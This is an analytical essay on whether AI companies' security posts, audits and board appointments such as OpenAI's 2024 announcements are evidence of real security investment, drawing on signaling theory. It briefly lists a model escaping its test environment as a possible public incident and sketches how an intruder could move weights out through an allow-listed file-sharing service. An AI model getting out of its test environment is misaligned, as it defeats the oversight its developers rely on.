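# Security announcements and board appointments at AI companies as evidence of security investment

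## What outsiders can see of security at an AI company

Security at an artificial intelligence (AI) company means protecting its computer systems, customer data and models from thieves, spies and hostile or careless insiders. This takes money, staff, computing power and the authority to overrule colleagues who want to move faster, which together make up the company's security investment. AI companies publish almost nothing about the size of that investment, so customers, investors and officials who want to know how well a company guards its models have to rely mostly on its announcements. These include posts about how it protects its research systems, notices that a former intelligence chief has joined the board, and interviews with executives. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is a useful case because it issued several such announcements in 2024, within weeks of a public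 quarrel over its priorities.

### Model weights and why they are hard to guard

The most valuable thing an AI company has to protect is the set of files containing its model weights. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. The final numbers are the weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a post about protecting weights, attributes their value to the sophisticated algorithms, curated data and vast computing resources that went into them.

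Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. In a study of weight theft, the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves. The thief could then run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage rules, and the developer could not recall the leaked copy. RAND counted at least one such leak, and arguably two, involving models among the most capable of their time, and pointed to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

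Some digital secrets can be kept offline, but model weights are useful only when they are online. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites can keep their master keys permanently offline, split into pieces that several people must bring together, and holders of cryptocurrency can do something similar with "cold wallets". Each question to ChatGPT, however, has to reach a machine that hosts the weights, and researchers need them on research systems to train the next model. OpenAI therefore has to defend both the machines that serve customers and the ones its own staff use. Encryption helps protect the weights in storage, but the company must decrypt them to run them.

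The weights of leading models run to terabytes, which makes a bulk copy easier to notice or block. RAND observed that most uses do not require anyone to read the whole file, so a company can put a narrow interface between its staff and the weights. Know-how is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, examines the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, which are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned them could skip years of work.

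At the highest levels of protection in that study, staff would work in isolated, shielded facilities, undergo government-standard vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. Companies might not be able to do some of this without government help. Much of the burden of security would therefore be slower research, which wouldn't appear in a security budget even if a company published one.

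### Why the spending stays out of sight

A privately held company in the United States has no general duty to tell the public what it spends on security or how many people work on it. Until late 2026, both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were in this position. Anthropic priced its initial public offering on November 18, with trading on the Nasdaq exchange expected the next day (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had submitted a confidential filing for a possible offering by June 8 but said it had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

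The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, requires them to describe how they handle material cybersecurity risks, which managers are responsible and with what expertise, and how the board oversees the matter (*Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure*, Federal Register, 2023). These disclosures don't include security spending or staff numbers, so a stock market listing reveals less than one might expect. In the SEC's summary table, which the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2023) reproduced, companies must describe their processes "if any".

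The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to disclose how often managers and the board discuss cybersecurity, mainly to keep the rule short. It also dropped a proposed requirement to disclose policies and procedures for identifying and managing threats because, according to the National Law Review, commenters argued that attackers could exploit the details.

Listed companies have to report material incidents, meaning those that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important in deciding whether to invest. In an SEC example relevant to AI companies, a firm whose intellectual property is stolen may suffer no immediate harm, but can still judge the theft material because it foresees harm as the thief sells the property to others. A private company does not have to report such incidents to investors at large, although other laws may require it to notify regulators or the people whose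 data a breach exposed.

RAND agreed that AI companies cannot responsibly share a good deal of information about their defenses because it could help attackers, but argued that policymakers still need some way to judge whether a company's measures amount to actual security. Its own study shows how far an outsider can get. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from leading AI companies, and published a scale of five security levels, but did not grade named companies. It judged that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security across the industry would require far more investment than companies seemed on course to make.

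A company's silence about its security is hard to interpret, because companies with strong defenses have good reason to withhold the details and those with weak defenses can give the same reason.

### What is left to read

Five kinds of material remain open to someone without access:

- posts and policy documents in which a company describes its defenses or makes commitments
- notices of appointments, whether to the board or to a senior security job
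- interviews and talks by executives
- leaks, resignations and warnings from staff
- incidents that become public, such as a break-in or a model that gets out of its test environment

A company chooses the wording and timing of its posts, appointment notices and interviews, and can decide not to publish when it has nothing flattering to report. It has much less control over what a departing employee writes or what an intruder does. It has partial control over outside audits, because it usually hires the independent firm and agrees on what the firm will check. OpenAI cited third-party audits in its 2024 post as part of its case for transparency, alongside its voluntary commitments to the White House.

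### Who listens, and what they can give

Customers are the most obvious audience for security announcements. A business will pay to send contracts, medical notes or source code through a model only if it believes the company running it will keep them safe. Governments can offer contracts, lighter regulation and, for the most demanding kinds of protection, practical help that no company can buy. Recruits bring scarce skills, and OpenAI's post ends by inviting readers to join the company, just after an appeal to apply for its cybersecurity grants. Members of the public have less to offer individually, but their confidence affects what politicians feel they must do.

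Anthropic offered investors about 956 million shares at $83 each, or roughly $79 billion before fees. What a company tells investors can sound very different from its publicity. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. It is less clear how closely investors attend to security. One organization told the SEC that only 10 to 20 percent of the 192 members who answered its survey reported shareholder questions on various cybersecurity topics. The SEC listed that survey among the arguments against new rules, and it predates the AI offerings, so it is weak evidence about the people buying Anthropic shares in 2026.

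Each of these audiences can reward a company for appearing secure, long before any of them could find out whether it is.

### Boards, committees and security chiefs

Many security announcements are about people, and their value as evidence depends on what those people can do. A company's board of directors hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions, usually including the annual budget. Most directors have no day-to-day job at the company. A board committee is a small group of directors who examine one subject closely and report to the rest. It can make decisions alone only if the full board gives it that power. The chief information security officer (CISO) is an executive who runs the security staff, chooses tools and leads the response to a break-in.

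Usually, the CISO requests a budget, the chief executive and finance chief set the amount within the total the board approves, and the CISO spends it. A director who knows security can ask awkward questions and press for more spending, but does not hire engineers or approve purchases.

The SEC once proposed that companies disclose any cybersecurity expertise on their boards. Supporters said this would help investors begin to assess a company. Opponents replied that directors need broad skills in overseeing risk, and one warned that hiring experts for the board might leave less money for defenses. The SEC dropped the proposal because it was persuaded that managers largely design and run security, and that directors without specialist knowledge often oversee it well. An expert director may still make a difference at a particular company, but the appointment is direct evidence about oversight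 and only indirect evidence about the security budget or staff.

### OpenAI in the spring of 2024

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI's fast-growing business abruptly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. But days later Altman was back and new directors were replacing the old ones. In March 2024, after an outside investigation, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and declared "full confidence" in his leadership. The board was still adding members that June, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*, carried by ABC News.

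In between, on May 14, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, announced that he was leaving, and Jan Leike immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned". The two had led the superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Fortune (2024) asked whether the company's safety staff was being hollowed out, and noted that another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had already left, reportedly fired over a leak.

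Sutskever left with a friendly message saying he was confident that OpenAI would build advanced AI safely. Leike was critical, writing on May 17 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership over core priorities for some time. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team and would fold its work into other research, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

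When OpenAI created its superalignment team, it made an unusually concrete public pledge to give the work 20 percent of its computing resources. Computing power is the company's main expense, as Lawfare pointed out. Outsiders could not check whether the team received its share, and they learned that something was wrong when Leike wrote, as he left, that his group had been "struggling for compute". The pledge was for safety research, which concerns how models behave, rather than security, which concerns who can access them. It is still a reason to be cautious about a company's promises of resources, since outsiders could learn little about what happened inside OpenAI even from a promise with a number in it.

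A Lawfare article concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, and Leike's account supports this conclusion. But Goldman and Kahn describe the departures as following months of tension after Altman's dismissal. A falling-out among leaders could have led to some of the same resignations even if OpenAI had not generally lost interest in safety.

OpenAI made security announcements both before and after Sutskever and Leike left in 2024. It published its post on secure infrastructure on May 3, eleven days before they left. In June it announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, would join its board. Fortune ran the Associated Press report under the headline *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). "Credibility" was the right word, because an appointment can add to it on the day of the press release.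 Hiring engineers, funding security and adopting slower, safer ways of working take months, if they happen at all, and outsiders can't see them. An announcement may show only that a company wants people to trust its security. Companies that invest heavily in security want that trust too, so the wish for it is not evidence for or against investment.

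## When a company's statement counts as evidence

A security announcement is evidence of strong security only if companies with strong security are more likely to make it than companies with weak security. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much the announcement should change a reader's estimate of the company's security. If every company would make the same statement, the ratio is one and the statement should not change that estimate, even if it is true.

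Some invented numbers show how much the ratio matters. Suppose an outsider thinks an AI company is equally likely to have strong or weak security, and the company then publishes a post describing its defenses. If 95 percent of companies with strong security and 85 percent of those with weak security would publish such a post, then out of 100 of each, 180 would publish, and 95 of those would have strong security. The outsider should therefore raise the estimated chance of strong security from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

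Suppose the company instead hires outside specialists to spend three months trying to break into its systems, and lets them publish what they find. If 60 percent of strong companies and 10 percent of weak ones would agree to this, 70 of the 200 would take the test, and 60 of those would be strong. The outsider's estimate of the chance that the company is strong should rise from 50 percent to about 86 percent.

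The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is about 1.12 for the post and 6 for the break-in test. Someone who starts at 20 percent should therefore reach only 22 percent after the post but 60 percent after the test. It would take about sixteen posts to match one test, even if each post were independent of the others, which is unlikely when the same communications staff write them all.

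With these numbers, a missing post is more informative than a published one. 5 of the strong companies and 15 of the weak ones would not post, so an outsider who finds no post should lower their estimate that the company is strong from 50 percent to 25 percent. Companies therefore have a reason to publish even when a post barely raises anyone's opinion of them.

### Why a weak company would hold back

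The usual explanation for the percentages above is cost. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) develops this explanation for hiring, where employers cannot see how productive applicants are beforehand but can see how much education they chose to get. Its central assumption is that education takes less money, time and effort for more productive people. Without that difference, everyone facing the same wages would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from a degree.

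In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount of education, *y*, costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises a worker's pay by 1. The more productive workers will study if *y\**/2 is less than 1, and the others won't if *y\** is more than 1. Everyone therefore studies if the threshold is below 1 and nobody does if it is above 2, but any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly.

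The same condition applies to a company that wants outsiders to believe its security is strong. Let *B* be the gain from being believed and *c* the cost of the signal. The signal separates strong companies from weak ones if

*c*(strong) < *B* < *c*(weak).

In the example of the post, again with invented figures, being believed would bring in contracts worth $10 million. A strong company spends $40,000 on writing and legal review, and a weak one spends $60,000 because its lawyers need longer to find wording that is both accurate and appealing. Both costs are far below $10 million, so both companies publish. Customers eventually notice that everyone does this and stop paying extra for it, but even a remaining gain of $100,000 would exceed either company's costs, so both would keep posting.

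The break-in test costs a strong company $3 million, mostly in fees and small repairs. It costs a weak company $25 million, because the testers will find serious flaws that it has to fix quickly, and some customers will leave when they read the results. Since $10 million is more than the strong company's cost but less than the weak one's, the strong company takes the test and the weak one declines. Real companies differ in what they stand to gain and in how well they know their own weaknesses, which is why 60 percent of strong companies and 10 percent of weak ones took the test in the earlier example, instead of 100 percent and 0 percent.

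If the gain rose to $40 million, perhaps because of a large government contract, the weak company would take the test too. But it would spend much of its $25 million on repairs, so its security would improve. Some security signals therefore also create the quality they are meant to reveal, unlike education in Spence's model, which only reveals a quality the worker already has. This gives customers a good reason to ask for such signals.

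In Spence's model, employers see how their new workers perform and correct their beliefs about what a degree is worth. Customers of an AI company rarely learn how good its security was unless it fails publicly, so they can go on trusting a worthless signal for years. Spence's model also shows that signaling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are productive and nobody signals, employers pay everyone 1.5. With an education threshold of 1.5, productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25. Strong companies may likewise prefer a market in which nobody pays for proof, so an industry without costly signals may still include strong companies.

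### What talk can do when it is free

Most announcements are closer to cheap talk, which is about as easy to say whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender who can send any message without effort or expense, and a receiver whose response affects them both. They found that the sender will reveal only which of several broad ranges the truth falls into. They also showed that, in one sense, such messages become more informative as the two parties' interests become more closely aligned.

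A small example shows why the ranges have to be broad. Suppose security runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. Customers want their trust to match the true level, while the company wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the company could name an exact level, it would always exaggerate a little, and customers would learn to ignore the number. Two messages can still be credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which customers take to mean 0.15 and 0.65 on average. A company at exactly 0.3 wants to be trusted at 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Every other company prefers the message that is true of it.

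The lower range shrinks as the company's wish for extra trust grows. Once the wish reaches 0.25, the range disappears and the company's statements carry no information. A company that wants as much trust as it can get, regardless of how much it has earned, is well past that point. AI companies selling to customers who cannot inspect their systems often come close to this extreme.

AI companies share some interests with their customers. A company that cannot protect classified documents doesn't want a defense agency to upload them and then blame the company for a leak. If the company advises customers not to send such material, that advice is believable, even though it is easy to give, because the company is turning away business. Its boasts about the same product deserve less weight.

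Reputation can also give a company a reason to be truthful. In Spence's model, job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of education makes their signals credible instead. OpenAI and Anthropic address the same customers and officials repeatedly, so a false statement could damage the credibility of everything they say later. But that risk can deter them only if someone would discover that the statement was false.

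### Four ways to make a statement cost something

Scholars of international relations have a similar problem, since a government that threatens war or promises peace has reasons to bluff. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make themselves credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that audiences at home will punish them if they back down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluffed with either method, and on average they did better by tying their hands.

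That result depends on keeping the two methods separate. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that mobilization costs money whatever happens and also improves a country's chances if war comes. Bluffing became possible in a model that included both effects. Security measures often combine the two effects in the same way, so an expensive measure can still be a bluff.

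*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) expanded Fearon's two mechanisms to four by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether the final cost depends on keeping the promise. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI and covered governments as well as companies. Its AI examples include public commitments to test models, investment in testing facilities, long-running verification, and spending on interpretable models. The security examples in this table are hypothetical.

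| Mechanism | When the company pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A contract that owes customers money if the company stores model weights unencrypted |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | A shielded building for the staff who handle weights |
| Installment costs | Later, often over years | No | A break-in test by outsiders every quarter for five years |
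| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it follows through | Rebuilding research systems to a standard that demanding customers will later pay for |

Tying hands works only if someone is likely to catch a broken promise. Suppose the contract in the table carries a penalty of $100 million. If a company that ignores its promise has a 25 percent chance of being caught, it faces an expected cost of $25 million, more than the $10 million it gains from being believed. At a 5 percent chance, the expected cost falls to $5 million and lying becomes profitable. Customers can't easily see storage practices inside a private network, so the company would probably need to give an auditor access for the penalty to deter lying.

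Sunk costs have a different weakness. A shielded building may cost a careless company as much as a careful one, and then the condition on *c* fails. The building can still separate the two if the careful company benefits more from it, for instance because it plans to do work there that the careless company would never do. More generally, a signal separates strong companies from weak ones whenever it is worth its cost to the strong ones but not to the weak ones. A high cost alone doesn't establish this, because a rich company can afford an impressive building and leave its staff working exactly as before.

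Installment costs can be very persuasive if the company cannot escape them. Quek's example is a nuclear base abroad, which a government has to maintain and guard long after building it. But Quek also noted that some installments are only promises, which the sender may stop paying unless a further commitment holds it to them. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its superalignment team was such a promise, since outsiders could see nothing that would have forced the company to honor it.

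A reducible cost is early spending on something that will be useful only if the company means what it says. Quek compared this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. A company that rebuilds its research systems to meet intelligence agencies' requirements can earn the money back by serving those agencies. If it never intended to keep up the standard, it would lose most of what it spent.

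Quek tested how people respond to the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country threatening war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out its threat. The country's signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a signal with a cost of 2 was no more credible than one with a cost of 0, but a signal with a cost of 10 was clearly more credible. Only reducible costs raised credibility both from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 10.

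Some evidence suggests that leaders respond to costs as well. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found, in a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, that both tying hands and sinking costs affected how leaders and the public judged a country's resolve. In an earlier experiment by Quek, however, participants who saw others sink costs were no more likely to give way, even though those with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, which made the signal informative.

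These experiments all concern threats between countries, and most measure what people believe, so they cannot show that a company is secure just because people believe it. But they do suggest that an informative signal can still fail to persuade, and that people may treat a slightly costly gesture much like free talk. They would be right to treat a post that costs $60,000 that way.

### The case study that angered OpenAI

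*Decoding Intentions* compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4 that described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The report treated this as an attempt to signal commitment to safety, but judged that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the report praised the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. *Decoding Intentions* classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

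Anthropic's delay is better evidence than a statement of principles, because Anthropic gave up income that a less cautious company would have wanted. But it is less clear that waiting was a smaller sacrifice for a cautious company than for a careless one. A company with an unfinished product, or too few computers to serve many users, would have lost little by waiting and could have explained the wait in the same way. The delay also concerned caution in releasing models, and a company can be slow to release a model and still guard its weights badly.

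The comparison was awkward for OpenAI because Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, sat on its board. Futurism, drawing on a New York Times report, described an email in which Altman reprimanded Toner and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. According to The Decoder's summary of a New Yorker article, Altman then spoke to other directors one by one about replacing Toner. When the directors talked to each other, they concluded he had misrepresented some of them as supporting the idea. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied it was manipulative, and described the argument as normal boardroom debate.

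The board dismissed Altman the month after the paper came out. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's later account that matters reached a crisis after the paper. Other people familiar with the board's thinking have described the episode as one of several that led the directors to lose trust in Altman, so the paper was probably not the whole cause.

The quarrel suggests that Altman saw *B*, the gain from being believed, as large. He worried about an academic report with few readers because one of them might be a regulator. The quarrel also shows how little control a company has over what its actions convey. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. OpenAI probably released ChatGPT as a product, but *Decoding Intentions* treats the release as information about the company's priorities.

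### Signals that companies can fake or outgrow

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) proposed a practical test called "fakeability", which asks how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Rosenstock argued that ethical declarations signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than those that don't.

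A company can easily say it takes security seriously whether or not it does. A false claim to encrypt all model weights is riskier, because an employee or an intruder could show that it is false. Passing a break-in test is very hard to fake if the testers are independent and publish their own findings, although the company might still steer them away from its weakest systems. Appointments are harder to classify, because a company can't fake a retired general's appointment to its board but can make the appointment without spending any more on security.

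Rosenstock also raised the problem of gamification, in which senders learn which signals the audience rewards and produce them without the behavior that used to accompany them. If customers begin to favor companies that hold a certain certificate, consultants will find the cheapest way to get one. Signals that arise as by-products of ordinary work may be more reliable, because nobody designed them for an audience. For example, a company that restricts access to its weights will need software to manage that access and engineers to maintain it, and its job advertisements may show evidence of both. But once outsiders start counting job advertisements, companies can post more of them. A signal can also be too expensive, Rosenstock noted, because a company that sends it may lose to competitors that don't.

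Even an honest signal can lose its value over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince rival governments that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubted the value of sacrifices that only convey information. If the eventual gain is large enough, an aggressive government will make those sacrifices, wait until it is powerful, and then do as it likes. They called this the power shift problem. They also described a type shift problem, in which a government makes a sincere promise but later changes its mind or comes under new leaders.

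Patell and Guest were writing about states, and the stakes for a company's customers are much lower, but AI companies have grown and changed quickly enough for both problems to apply. A $25 million penalty might restrain a small laboratory but would have little effect on a company the size of Anthropic. The turnover at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 is an example of type shift, since the priorities of its earlier directors and safety leaders are weak evidence of their successors' priorities.

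Patell and Guest saw more promise in measures that change what an actor will later want to do, or that remove an option altogether. They called the latter "foreclosure guarantees". In computer security, an equivalent might be hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. If an outsider could confirm that the hardware was there and that managers could not switch it off, the managers' sincerity would matter much less. Patell and Guest also suggested that if rivals are unsure how dangerous the United States would be, it may need to reassure them only somewhat. Many customers are similarly unsure about a company's security, and modestly better evidence could be enough for them to sign a contract.

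### Why silence is hard to read

Economists have a well-known argument that silence is bad news. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that Grossman and Milgrom each assumed, in 1981 papers, that a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In cheap talk, by contrast, the sender can say anything. If companies cannot lie and disclosure is free, strong companies will disclose their strength, and the rest will have to disclose too.

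Suppose security comes in five equally common grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and customers assume that a silent company has the average grade of all silent companies. If every company is silent, customers assume a grade of 3, so companies with grades 4 and 5 prove their grades to get credit for them. The companies still silent now average 2, so those with grade 3 prove theirs too. The average then falls to 1.5, and companies with grade 2 do the same. Only companies with grade 1 stay silent, and customers can infer their grade from their silence.

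This chain breaks down for security because details of a company's defenses can help an attacker. Suppose proving its grade harms a company as much as losing two and a half grades of trust. The best companies would gain only two grades by disclosing, so they would stay silent, and so would everyone else. Customers should then still assume a silent company is a 3. If the harm equaled only one and three-quarter grades, only companies with grade 5 would disclose, and a silent company could be anything from 1 to 4.

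The argument also holds only if the company offers proof that customers can check and knows how good its own security is. Most security posts offer no proof, and a company may not know about a flaw, or even about an intruder already inside its systems. CSET recognized the difficulty of offering proof when it listed the tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs of costly signals.

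How much a company's silence should worry outsiders therefore depends on what it withholds. Companies have obvious reasons to keep network diagrams and detection methods private. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing whether an outside firm tested the company last year, or whether the CISO can delay a product launch. A total security budget might reveal a little, but much less than a list of what the company bought. If a company refuses to publish even facts that would be safe to share, Grossman and Milgrom's argument regains some of its force. It is still not conclusive, because lawyers often advise against any disclosure that the law does not require.

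### Reassurance and symbolic adoption

Reassurance is communication meant to lower an audience's worry, whether or not the risk has fallen. It can work on people who don't consider which other companies would have said the same thing. In the opening example, the post should have moved a reader's estimate from 50 to 53 percent. If a more trusting reader went to 80 percent, the extra 27 points would be reassurance unsupported by evidence.

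The online essay *You can't signal to rubes* argues that people often use "signaling" for any behavior that tricks a naive audience into a good opinion, when a real signal has to persuade people who understand the sender's incentives. AI companies address both audiences at once. An intelligence agency deciding whether to buy a model can demand to inspect the company's systems, while a member of the public may see only a headline about a new board member.

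Symbolic adoption happens when a company announces or formally creates a policy or body without putting it into practice. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations often adopt formal structures because the people around them expect it. They may then leave a gap between those structures and their staff's daily work so that they can keep working efficiently. For example, an AI company might set up a security committee that meets on schedule and keeps minutes, while engineers still copy model weights to whichever machine is convenient. Researchers have measured such gaps in other industries.

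Directors may create a committee they believe in but fail to give it staff or the power to stop a project. A committee created for show may also acquire a determined chair who uses its formal existence to start demanding reports. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from an announcement made the day the committee is created, because the difference lies in what happens afterwards.

A company's statement can both reassure people and inform them. When a company publishes the results of a tough break-in test that it passed, its customers rightly worry less. The company may have only wanted good publicity, but a company with weak security would have found the test too hard to pass. A statement can also inform people while alarming them, as when a company warns investors about a serious flaw in its defenses. The motive behind an announcement is therefore a poor guide to its value as evidence.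 It is more useful to ask how hard it would be for a company with weak security to make the same announcement.

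## What OpenAI's 2024 security posts say and leave out

OpenAI published two posts about protecting its models in the spring of 2024. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published on May 3, proposed six kinds of protection that the company thought advanced AI would need. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published on June 5, covers the supercomputers on which OpenAI trains its models and the controls it already had around them. The June post bears more directly on security investment, because a company can describe protections it hopes for without having paid for any.

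### Six protections for the future

The most technical of the six proposals concerns the specialized chips that run AI models. A company ordinarily has to decrypt its weights on a server before they reach the chip, so an intruder on that server can copy them. OpenAI wanted each chip to have its own cryptographic identity. The chip would prove that it was genuine and that nobody had tampered with it, then receive encrypted weights that only an authorized chip could decrypt, so an intruder on the server could copy only unreadable files. Users' questions could also stay encrypted until they reached the chip. OpenAI acknowledged that early versions of this technology were only just reaching the market, that the equivalent on ordinary processors had had security flaws, and that success was "far from given".

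OpenAI also wanted to be able to run its most sensitive systems cut off from the internet. Because cloud customers often share machines, OpenAI called for barriers strong enough that a break-in at one customer could not expose another's weights. It also wanted to prevent the cloud provider's own engineers and technicians from accessing the weights without authorization. For data centers, it expected fortified buildings, constant monitoring, a ban on carrying storage devices in or out, and rules requiring two people for sensitive tasks. It was "eager to explore" remote kill switches that would isolate a data center or wipe its data if someone got in.

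The other proposals were to audit infrastructure suppliers against security standards, including new ones written for AI; to use AI to defend networks; and to continue research and build enough overlapping defenses that one failure would not expose everything.

Other organizations would have to do much of the work the May post describes. Chipmakers would have to build the chips, cloud providers to isolate customers from one another and limit what their own engineers can do, and standards bodies to write the new audits. OpenAI ran its research on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so the post reads in part like a list of requirements from a large customer. Such a list can help, since suppliers pay attention to what their biggest customers want, but the suppliers would bear much of the initial cost.

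In the six proposals, OpenAI clearly described only one defense as already in use, which was running its own models over security records too large for human analysts to read. The post's closing section is headed "We are building and investing to achieve these goals", but it contains no spending figure, team size or date. OpenAI asked there for grant and job applications, and otherwise wrote only that its work continued every day.

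The industry has since moved in the direction OpenAI proposed for chips. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an online essay, says that Apple, Google and Meta all run systems of this general kind and that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two designs, one that builds the protection into the AI chip and one that links the chip to a protected area of an ordinary processor. A VentureBeat article on encryption in Nvidia's newer systems cited a survey in which 18 percent of organizations already used such technology in production and 57 percent were piloting it. The survey came from the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, so the figures may be too high. OpenAI picked a sensible direction, but other companies' progress doesn't show what OpenAI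 itself spent. OpenAI also set no deadline, so nobody can say whether it is late.

### The controls OpenAI said it had

Under the controls described in the June post, an OpenAI researcher who wants to work with the weights of an unreleased model connects over a private network and signs in through Microsoft's identity service. That service looks for unusual logins and can require extra checks. To open the storage that holds the weights, the researcher applies through AccessManager, a service OpenAI built for itself. More than one person has to approve the request, and the permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it. GPT-4 suggests which permission to request, to help staff avoid broad roles that give more access than they need, and people check its suggestions.

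Other controls apply once the researcher's program is running. Kubernetes, software that spreads work across many machines, limits what each program can do. For "some higher-risk tasks" OpenAI adds gVisor, which further isolates a program from the machine it runs on. Programs can send data out of the research environment only to destinations on an approved list. OpenAI keeps passwords and keys in a separate managed store. Engineers who want to change the infrastructure's code need approval from colleagues, and automated checks enforce the expected settings with every change, usually several times a day.

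A stolen password should not be enough to reach the weights, because the thief would also need a current permission that several people had approved. Expiring permissions reduce the number of accounts worth stealing. An intruder who did reach the weights would still have to get them past the outbound block. But if the block's list of allowed destinations includes a popular file-sharing service, the intruder can open an account there and send the weights to it.

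OpenAI wrote that its own staff and outsiders simulated attacks on the research environment, and that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had carried out a penetration test. It left out the firm's name, the date and the results. It was still "exploring" which formal security standards the research environment should meet. OpenAI's list of certifications says its certificate for ISO 27001, a widely used international security standard, covers ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the service through which other businesses use its models. The certificate gives customers some evidence about the security of the systems that handle their data, but little about the systems where OpenAI trains its next model.

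### Sorting the claims

The claims in the two posts fall into three groups, which differ in what OpenAI would have to give up to make them and who could disprove them.

| Kind of claim | Examples | What the claim costs | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | Several approvers for access to weights; outbound traffic blocked by default; models that scan security records | The control itself and slower research, if the claim is true; the risk of exposure, if it is false | Staff who use the controls, and hired testers |
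| Aspiration | Weights that only authorized chips can unlock; kill switches; a security standard for the research environment | Little beyond writing time | Almost nobody, because there is no deadline |
| Hedged | Weight protections that "may include" four measures; permitted exceptions; extra isolation for some tasks | Little, because the wording also fits weak practice | Only someone who knows how often the control applies |

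The most important hedge is in the June post's section on protecting weights, where OpenAI introduced its list of protections with "These measures may include". That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to any of them. The items themselves are more definite, and one states that the research environment allows outbound traffic only to approved destinations. Earlier in the post, OpenAI also wrote without hedging that access to storage containing weights "requires multi-party approval". A lawyer may have added the "may", or the writers may have wanted room to change their methods. Either way, the list still has some value as evidence, but the unhedged statements elsewhere in the post deserve more weight.

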